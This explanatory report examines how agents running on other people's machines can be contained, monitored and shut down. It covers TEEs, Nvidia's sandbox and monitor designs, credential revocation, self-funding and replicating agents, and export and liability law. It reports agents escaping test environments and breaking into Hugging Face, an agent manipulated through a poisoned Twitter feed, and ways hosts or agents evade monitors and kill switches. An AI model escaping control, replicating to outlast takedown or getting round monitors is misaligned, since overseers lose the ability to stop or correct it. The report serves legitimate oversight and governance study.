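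A guardrail may miss unsafe content even when there is proof that it ran. The content filter that Jin, Duan and colleagues used recognised only 54 percent of the unsafe examples in their test. A malicious developer can also look for ways to get past it, because its code is public. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, which might bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the TEE. The researchers suggest limiting the private part to prompts, but the maintenance agent can't do its job without running commands. They also warn against presenting the system as proof of safety.

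Their system mainly defends against a dishonest developer. It ran on Amazon's servers and assumes that Amazon measures the code correctly and protects the signing keys. In the accounting company's case, Amazon would be the host.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, which protects whole agents with AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100. It enforces a policy on what they do and keeps tamper-evident logs. In a benchmark that targets agents' connections to their tools, Omega's policies prevented a range of attacks, and Omega performed about as well as a system without a TEE. Its guarantees depend on the processor's keys, so attacks that extract such keys would undermine those guarantees.

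Some developers already use TEEs to issue signed receipts for agents' decisions. EigenCloud's *Your AI Agent Could Be Lying. These 15 Can't* describes 15 demonstration projects on the company's own platform. One of them, a safety checker, found two faults in another, a puzzle game by the same developer. The game gave players random words instead of the clues they had paid for, and it leaked to OpenAI parts of the secret they were trying to guess. An attestation would have correctly identified which program was running, but not shown that it was faulty. A third project answers questions about health data and sends its prompts to Anthropic, so the TEE doesn't hide them from the model's provider.

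### When the machine's owner is the overseer

In September 2026, after several AI labs reported that agents had escaped from test environments, Nvidia launched a design for containing agents. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (Nvidia, 2026) argues that agents need security controls that don't depend on their good behaviour, much as a browser isolates web pages.

One of the platform's two parts is OpenShell, an open-source program that runs each agent in a sandbox. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell* page, a supervisor outside the sandbox checks the agent's requests against a policy. The supervisor can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps the real logins out of the sandbox and inserts them only into requests that pass the check.

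The second part, Sentry, runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor in the server. Nvidia (2026) says in *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* that this processor sits on the agent's only path to the model. Sentry inspects the traffic between them and checks the server's memory for signs of tampering or misbehaviour. Nvidia says that people can trust Sentry even when they can't trust "host resources". Nvidia uses "host" to mean the server's main processor and its software, not the server's owner. An agent that takes over the operating system can't switch Sentry off, but the owner still decides whether to use Sentry and how to configure it.

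This suits a company that runs agents on its own machines. In December 2026, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) announced that OpenShell was coming to desktop agents from Perplexity and ServiceNow. A user who owns the computer and sets the policy has good reason to want it enforced.

Several of the platform's assumptions fail when the hardware's owner may be dishonest. Nvidia's OpenShell documentation lists only threats from the agent, such as uploading private files or stealing logins, but a dishonest owner can do the same without the agent. The owner can also write a lax policy. OpenShell includes a tool that proves whether a policy stays within the operator's limits, but a dishonest operator can set limits that permit anything. The supervisor has to hold the real logins, and it runs on the owner's machine. The owner can bypass the single path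 to the model by running another copy of the agent on a server without Sentry. Nvidia says that Sentry keeps a tamper-evident trace of what agents do, but this helps a remote customer only if the customer can verify the trace without relying on the owner.

Nvidia also recommends OpenShell for protecting the host from the customer. Nvidia's *What is the best way to run AI agents submitted by users* advises companies that run other people's agents to use OpenShell to keep those agents away from the companies' files and networks.

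### Who should hold the login?

Many agent frameworks come with instructions for developers to store passwords and keys as unencrypted settings, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Both the agent and the host can read them there.

A common remedy is a broker, a separate program that adds the login to the agent's requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026) and *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) both describe one, and OpenShell's supervisor does the same job. The agent doesn't have the password, so a malicious web page can't trick the agent into revealing it. But these brokers run on the same machine as the agent, so an untrusted host can still take the login from the broker.

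*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) moves the signing key into a security chip that signs data but never releases the key. Developers can use such keys to sign the code changes they submit. A host can't copy the key, but it can use the chip in its machine to sign a malicious change. The paper adds several layers of software to prevent a compromised agent from misusing the chip, but an untrusted host controls that software. Still, the host can't sign anything more once it no longer has the chip.

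*AgentKernel* (2026) describes an option to keep the key in a TEE and sign there. The host's software then cannot read the key unless the TEE is compromised.

In another scheme from the Ethereum forum, the key stays on the user's phone or laptop, away from the host. The device signs a transaction only after the server proves that the agreed agent produced it. According to the post, such proofs are very hard to produce for the most advanced models. Newer systems can prove in minutes that a reply came from a 32-billion-weight model, but the proof doesn't show that the agent's inputs were genuine. A commenter suggests a cloud key service that signs on the agent's behalf and restricts what it can request. A host that impersonates the agent can still make every request the service allows.

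Narrow permissions matter wherever the key is stored. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design published in November, stores keys in hardware, and each key works with only one service. A person signs a mandate that limits what the agent may do, and can approve individual actions from another device. Records link every action to the credential and the person who authorised it.

The accounting company could give its agent a login that can propose changes to one project but can't publish them. A host that misused the login could submit bad proposals and read that project's code, but it couldn't send anything directly to the people who install the software. If a person at the company approves each release, the approval has to cover the exact code, or the host could swap the code afterwards. Zhao and colleagues point out that even a properly recorded approval doesn't show that the person understood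 what they were approving.

### Encryption also hides the agent from an honest host

A TEE protects against a dishonest host by hiding what the agent does, so an honest host can't notice if the agent is doing harm. Data centre staff may be the first to see an agent attack other systems, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The customer may not be watching, or may have ordered the attack.

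Sentry's memory monitor, Argus, depends on access that a TEE is designed to block. According to Nvidia's documentation, Argus analyses snippets of a server's working memory from the separate processor. If the agent ran in a virtual machine with encrypted memory, a monitor outside that machine should find only ciphertext. A gateway that inspects traffic has a similar problem, because it can't read messages that the agent has encrypted end to end.

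An honest host can still see the pattern of the agent's traffic, which might reveal that the agent is probing thousands of machines. The host couldn't tell from that pattern whether a single submission to a repository contains a bug fix or malicious code.

A customer can keep the agent private from the host and still monitor it from inside the TEE. That doesn't reassure a host that distrusts the customer, because the customer chooses the monitor. Proof-of-guardrail partly resolves this by letting outsiders verify, without seeing the agent's prompts or code, that a particular public filter ran. But the filter in Jin, Duan and colleagues' test missed 46 percent of the unsafe examples.

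## Who can stop an agent that runs on other people's machines?

A host may stop an agent that the customer wants to keep running. It may also continue to run an agent that the customer wants stopped, or keep a copy of it.

The customer usually notices when a host halts an agent, because the work stops arriving, and can then restart the agent from a backup on another machine. The customer may never notice that a host has kept a copy, because the host can say it deleted the agent whether or not it did. In *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), a developer who builds agents for trusted execution environments (TEEs) said it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good.

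A customer can face both problems at once. If the accounting company's maintenance agent stops responding, the machine may have failed, or the host may have cut the connection and left the agent running. If the company starts a replacement immediately, two agents may be using the same login and could submit conflicting fixes or pay the same bill twice. The company can avoid this by cancelling the old login before giving the replacement a new one.

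### Which methods need the host's help

| Method | Who has to act | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | The host | Saved copies that the host can restart |
| Delete the weights | The host | Any other copy, including public downloads |
| Revoke the logins | The services that accept them | A running agent with its data and access to open websites |
| Stop paying | The customer | An agent that someone else pays for |
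| Withhold decryption keys | The customer | An agent that already has its keys in memory |

Only the host can end the process or delete the weights on its machine, so a customer who distrusts the host can't rely on either. Deleting the weights achieves even less if the model is open-weight, because the host can download it again. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models can "spread irreversibly".

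Revoking the logins works even on copies the customer doesn't know about, because every copy that uses the repository login loses access at once. However, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from permanently removing the agent's identity and all its permissions. After revocation alone, the agent's registration and its trusted links to other services may survive, and an intruder could use them later. To prevent this, the accounting company would have to delete the agent's account in its central identity system, which should then notify every connected service.

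Stopping payment works on a host that runs the agent for profit, because running it uses electricity and ties up a GPU, but a host that wants to misuse the agent can cover those costs itself.

A customer who runs the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can refuse to release the decryption key the next time the machine starts, which leaves the disk encrypted. This doesn't stop an agent that is already running, because the customer released the key when it started. Refusing also doesn't work if the host has broken the TEE and copied the key. Once a hostile host has a readable copy of the agent, the customer can only limit what that copy can access.

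### Permissions that run out

If the agent's login expires after an hour unless the company renews it, the company can cut off the agent by not renewing it. The host can't block an expiry the way it can block a stop command.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes this a rule for every permission. A permission consists of a resource, an operation, a set of conditions and a time limit, and the system deletes it when the time is up. An agent may pass a permission on to a sub-agent (another agent that it starts to do part of the work), but only under the condition

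*τ*(sub-agent) ≤ *τ*(agent),

where *τ* is the time limit. If the main agent's permission ends at 17:00, a sub-agent that it starts at 16:30 gets half an hour at most. This also limits the damage from a stolen permission, because the thief can use it only until it expires.

The service that accepts the permission has to check the time limit, because the host could simply set its own machine's clock back.

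Short login limits protect the company from a host that won't stop running the agent, but they make unwanted stops more likely. If a login lasts one hour, the host keeps access for at most an hour after the company stops renewing it, compared with up to 30 days for a month-long login. But the company has to renew a one-hour login 24 times a day, and the agent loses access if the renewal server fails for longer than an hour.

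### Stopping the sub-agents too

By the time the customer wants to stop an agent, it may have handed work to other agents or scheduled work for later. Alan Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that stopping an agent may require action against each of its sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites this observation and proposes a "legal kill switch", agreed by contract, that cancels an agent's credential and every credential derived from it.

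*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a fuller procedure for researchers who test agents. A shutdown controller keeps records of what each agent has started. To stop an agent, it uses these records to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It then searches for anything still running or able to restart. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work too. It may not be able to undo what an agent has already done outside the test, such as changing another organisation's system.

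The procedure requires that the agents can't alter the records or the controls. On a rented machine, the host must not be able to alter them either, or it could leave a sub-agent off the list. Cancelling a whole chain of credentials doesn't depend on such a list. If the repository checks that the main agent's credential is still valid before accepting a sub-agent's, then cancelling the main agent's credential also blocks sub-agents the company doesn't know about. It doesn't block a sub-agent that got access another way, such as through an account it opened itself.

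In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list controls that include shutdown that passes down to sub-agents, limited lifespans and caps on the number of agents. They explain that a company that governs every agent in a system can act on all of them. If it shares a platform with other firms, it depends on rules agreed with those firms, and on the open internet there is no central authority. So if the accounting company's agent hires another firm's agent to translate a manual, the company can stop its own agent but may only be able to ask the other firm to stop the translator.

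### Agents that nobody is supposed to control

All these methods assume a customer who wants to keep control, but some developers deliberately give it up. Hu and colleagues study agents that hold their own cryptographic keys, manage their own money and social media accounts, and make decisions without human intervention. Their developers place them in TEEs or in *smart contracts*, which are programs that a blockchain network's computers run jointly so that no single party can alter them.

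The researchers trace the trend to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey launched in June 2024. It posted on Twitter, had its own crypto wallet and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Fans then created a token in its honour, whose value peaked at $1 billion, according to Hu and colleagues. Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the chatbot's assets, with a board to guide its development. This suggests that people could still control Truth Terminal.

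"Set The Pet Rock Free", an art experiment by Flashbots, ran an agent built with the ElizaOS framework entirely inside a TEE. Spore.fun uses the same framework for agents that issue tokens, compete and produce new agents. By December 2024, the tokens of all such agents had a combined market value of $10 billion, though token values reflect speculation more than agents' earnings.

Hu and colleagues interviewed eight people, mostly developers and founders, for 60 to 90 minutes each to find out why people build these agents. They also analysed eight recorded talks and panels from a 2025 Ethereum conference. They found many of the interviewees through personal contacts, and most of the speakers have a stake in the technology, so the study is better evidence of what these people want than of how well their agents work.

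The main motive was distrust of people. One interviewee said that investors trust an agent with a token's keys because a human holder might suddenly sell everything. Another asked how anyone could invest in an agent without knowing it had no back door, and saw a trusted execution environment (TEE) as the only solution. Others wanted to avoid systems that a single company can edit.

In practice, most of the agents still depend on somebody. One interviewee pointed out that the AI models and the program connecting them don't run on a blockchain, and that the agents act on ordinary commercial platforms. Another said that most agents collapse when someone cuts off their data or their access to a model. A third described an agent whose developer couldn't open its email or Twitter account, but that interviewee's company also offers a key management system through which one person, several people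 jointly or a vote of members can still decide to update an agent.

The host can still stop an agent in a TEE by switching off the machine. Spore.fun relies on this, and the server stops running an agent if the market value of the agent's token falls for two weeks. A TEE mainly limits the person who launched the agent, who may have no way to change it or to make every host stop running it.

Hu and colleagues see a dilemma in this. The technology removes the need to trust a human operator, but people must then trust a language model that makes mistakes and can be deceived. On Spore.fun, for example, adversaries filled an agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent mistook the token for its own. If the developer builds in a switch to deal with such failures, people have to trust whoever controls the switch, which the design was meant to avoid.

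### The case for having no switch

People who want agents without an off switch have a serious argument. A switch gives control to a particular person or firm rather than to humanity in general, and the people who rely on the agent may have good reason to fear whoever controls it.

If 500 people pay into a fund managed by an agent, a founder who can stop the agent and replace its program can also take the money. Promising not to isn't enough, because the founder may go bankrupt, sell the company or lose the password to a thief. A government could also order the founder to stop an agent that manages a fund for an opposition newspaper. A commercial platform can stop an agent just by suspending its account. If nobody can stop the agent or replace its program, a thief can't steal that power and a government can't order anyone to use it.

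The argument also applies to AI as a whole. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that widely shared AI could keep people and countries from depending on a few powerful companies. If those companies can switch off every capable agent, they have power over everyone who needs one.

This is a better argument for a simple program than for a language model. A smart contract that releases a payment when both parties sign does the same thing every time, and people can read its code before they use it. At the Ethereum conference, Tomasz Stanczak of the software company Nethermind contrasted such strict code with language models that hallucinate and make surprising decisions. The 500 investors would be safe from the founder, but nobody could step in if someone tricked the agent into making a terrible investment.

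Fear of one person controlling the off switch is also a reason to divide that power instead of abolishing it. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees suggested human "counselors" who can veto unusual or risky actions. Counselors who can only veto can't take the money, but they could still block a payment for political reasons, so someone who fears censorship above all may reject even this. That objection has some force for an agent that only publishes texts, but much less for one that can spend other people's savings or run code on their computers.

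### Agents that pay their own way

An agent without a controller still needs someone to pay for its computing. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine what would happen if an agent could pay for its own computing. They define four levels of independence and present them as a risk analysis, not a recommendation to build such systems.

| Level | What is new | What the overseer loses | What still works |
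|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | The agent acts over many steps, but a person supplies its accounts, computing and money | Nothing yet | Ending the process or revoking its logins |
| 2. Self-funding | Its income covers its costs | The power to stop it by ending payment | Shutting down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3. Replicating | It can continue on other machines | The power to stop it at one host | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
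| 4. Adaptive | It changes its own methods when conditions change | Lasting benefit from any one countermeasure | Joint action by many hosts and services |

The right-hand column for the fourth level is an inference. Qu and colleagues say only that no single organisation would control such an agent.

An agent reaches the second level when its expected income is at least as high as its operating costs. These include running the model, using tools, renting computers, transaction fees and repeating failed work. At the third level, the agent persists if

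*λ*(spawn) > *λ*(takedown),

meaning that new copies appear faster than others remove them.

Under this condition, the overseer's goal is also for hosts to find and remove copies quickly, though they don't have to remove every copy at once. Suppose each copy produces another every ten days on average, and hosts find and remove each copy after an average of five. The number of copies then halves about once a week, and 100 copies shrink to one in roughly 46 days. If hosts take 20 days instead of five, the number doubles about every two weeks. Even when the average removal time is short, a few hosts that never look or that refuse to act may be enough to keep some copies running.

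Qu and colleagues expect early versions of these agents to share their income with their developers, who would otherwise have little financial reason to build them. This would help an overseer, because investigators could trace the payments from an agent to its developer. If all copies of an agent draw on a wallet shared with the developer, the developer can also stop them by withdrawing the funds. Someone who launches an agent as an experiment or out of malice may leave no payments to trace.

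### Can agents earn a living?

Qu and colleagues found no fully self-sovereign agents in April 2026. Existing projects mostly depended on one source of income, usually the sale of a joke token. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance jobs, a leading agent completed 2.5 percent of the jobs to a professional standard. Errors built up over long tasks, and agents that changed their own instructions sometimes lost abilities.

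The paper also cites a user's report that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The maker of another system said it cost about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. These figures come from different systems and leave out some costs, but together they suggest that an agent in a low-cost niche might have come close to breaking even.

Running a real business was harder. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to have its model Claude run a small office shop. In the first attempt, published in June 2025, Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked, and lost money. In December 2025, improved models with a second agent as "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's offices. But the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered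 live fish.

These tests used agents from 2025. Agents have improved rapidly since, so the results don't show the limits of those available in December 2026. Agents have also become cheaper to run. The drop of about three quarters in Anthropic's token price, for example, would reduce a daily bill of $40 to about $9. However, many of Claude's losses came from customers who talked it into bad deals. An agent with its own money would attract more such people and have nobody to refuse them on its behalf.

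Qu and colleagues argue that economic difficulty may delay self-funding agents but doesn't rule them out, since an agent only has to be profitable in a narrow field or for part of the time. They concede that cloud firms and governments can make such agents rarer, but not that they can prevent them altogether. This is a weak claim, since no rule prevents every violation, and the number of agents and how long they last matter a great deal to the people they might harm. But Qu and colleagues are right that even a few could be important, as early computer viruses were.

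### Is the data centre still an off-switch?

Governments that want to be able to stop dangerous AI have usually focused on data centres. As Kryś and colleagues explain, anyone can download an open model, but running a powerful one at scale takes specialised computers that few people can afford. Most of these computers are in large clusters, so the authorities can find them and order their owners to act.

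A *peer-to-peer* network could remove this point of intervention. Its machines coordinate directly with each other, admit new members without approval and reorganise when one of them fails. If such a network trained or ran a model, there would be no central operator to receive an order. Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from large AI companies spreading one training run over several of their own data centres. In that case, the company is still in charge and can stop the run.

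In mid-2025, no training network was fully decentralised. Many token-paid networks also have a company at the centre. Manifold Labs controls the key server on Targon, and Eigen Labs coordinates Darkbloom. A court could order either company to stop giving an agent work, but the order wouldn't erase a copy that a host had already taken.

Whether peer-to-peer networks could replace data centres also depends on speed and cost. But a single good gaming PC can run a 32-billion-weight model compressed to 4 bits per weight, so an agent that uses such a model needs neither a data centre nor a peer-to-peer network. Rules aimed at large clusters would not cover it.

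A model with 400 billion weights needs about 200 gigabytes of memory, even at 4 bits per weight. If each home PC has a GPU with 24 gigabytes, holding the weights takes nine PCs. Each new token depends on the one before and has to pass through all nine. If sending data from one home to the next takes 30 milliseconds, the network delay alone is 270 milliseconds per token. A reply of 4,096 tokens then takes at least 18 minutes, and a task with 50 such replies takes more than 15 hours. Software that predicts several tokens at a time can shorten this. The network can also serve many customers in parallel, but that doesn't speed up any one agent's replies.

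The chain is also fragile. If each PC is available 95 percent of the time, all nine are available together only 63 percent of the time. The network therefore needs spare machines, each holding part of the model.

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a 2026 network. They show why ordinary customers with large models have little reason to leave the data centre, where connections between GPUs are far faster and tokens are now so cheap that home hosts earn very little. Scattered machines appeal mainly to people who care more about staying online than about speed. They could also rent a few eight-GPU servers from small firms in different countries, which would be much faster than a chain of home PCs. The authorities could still contact the hosts, but there would be many more of them, and some might not cooperate.

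Training a model tolerates delay better than running an agent does. Newer methods let machines work separately for long periods before they combine their results, which can reduce communication by a factor of up to 500. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with about ten billion weights, machines on different continents combined their results once every 38 minutes. As of mid-2025, models trained this way still did worse on tests than others of similar size.

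The amount of computing available therefore limits decentralised training more than slow connections do. Volunteers can supply a lot of computing power. Folding@home, a protein-simulation project, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, though Kryś and colleagues warn that AI needs a different kind of computation. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead because those companies can adopt the same methods and own far more GPUs. For that reason, Kryś and colleagues think export controls on chips will remain useful.

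### What hosts have to know about their customers

The newest legal duty on hosts comes from those export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, a data centre could therefore let a foreign customer remotely use chips that would have needed a licence to ship to that customer.

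A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exception. BIS (2026) says it should stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A data centre that already provided such customers with significant computing power has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

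Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A small host with one eight-GPU server reaches about 1 percent of that. The rule adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres that share work and data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster sees the method for adding it up as a key issue for public comments, and it is unclear whether a loose network of independent hosts would count as linked.

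*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring data centres to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns those customers. This is narrower than a general duty to know every customer, because it concerns where the customer's owners are based, not what the customer's agent does. A host could comply fully and still run a harmful agent for a customer in a permitted country. On a permissionless network, where customers and hosts are strangers, it may be hard to find anyone who could do the check. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on broader know-your-customer schemes was progressing too slowly.

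The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems more directly. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it divides duties among providers of models, providers of systems built on those models and deployers of those systems. Most agents count as AI systems, but most of the duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as education or the administration of justice. In June 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A host that only rents out a machine doesn't fit easily into any of the three roles. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act works poorly when responsibility is spread over many parties, as it is with agents.

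### Who answers for the harm?

The law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person, so an injured party has to find a human or a company to sue. Qu and colleagues say courts usually look to the developer, the deployer or the operator. In 2025, for example, a judge in Florida allowed a product liability case to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

If the accounting company's agent damages another firm's systems, that firm can identify the company and sue it. The company can then try to recover its loss from the host if the host is a cloud firm with a known name and address and they have a contract. It has little hope of recovering its loss from an anonymous host on a token-paid network. Even if the network confiscates the host's deposit, the company may get none of it, as on Gonka.

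If the agent has no customer either, the injured party may have nobody to sue. Hu and colleagues list the developer who gave up control, the hosts, and the token holders who set up the agent as possible defendants, but say the law has not settled the question. They add that the agent may operate across borders and that punishing whoever launched it may not stop it.

Hosts and operators are within reach of some country's law if the authorities can find them. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees thought their team was legally responsible for what its agent did because the team controlled whether the agent kept running, even though someone else had created a token associated with it. A host that runs a TEE can argue that it couldn't see what the agent was doing. That argument is weaker once someone has told the host about the harm, because the host can still switch off the machine.

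Qu and colleagues discuss giving such agents a limited legal status so that courts could fine them and require them to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that full personhood could shield people who use agents to cause harm, and they would also hold liable anyone who enables or profits from an agent. They want authorities to be able to freeze or seize the agent's money too. But they describe crypto wallets as impossible to disable within the payment network, so there may be nobody a court can order to freeze one. The court would then have to turn to the businesses that accept the agent's money, including the hosts that rent it computers.
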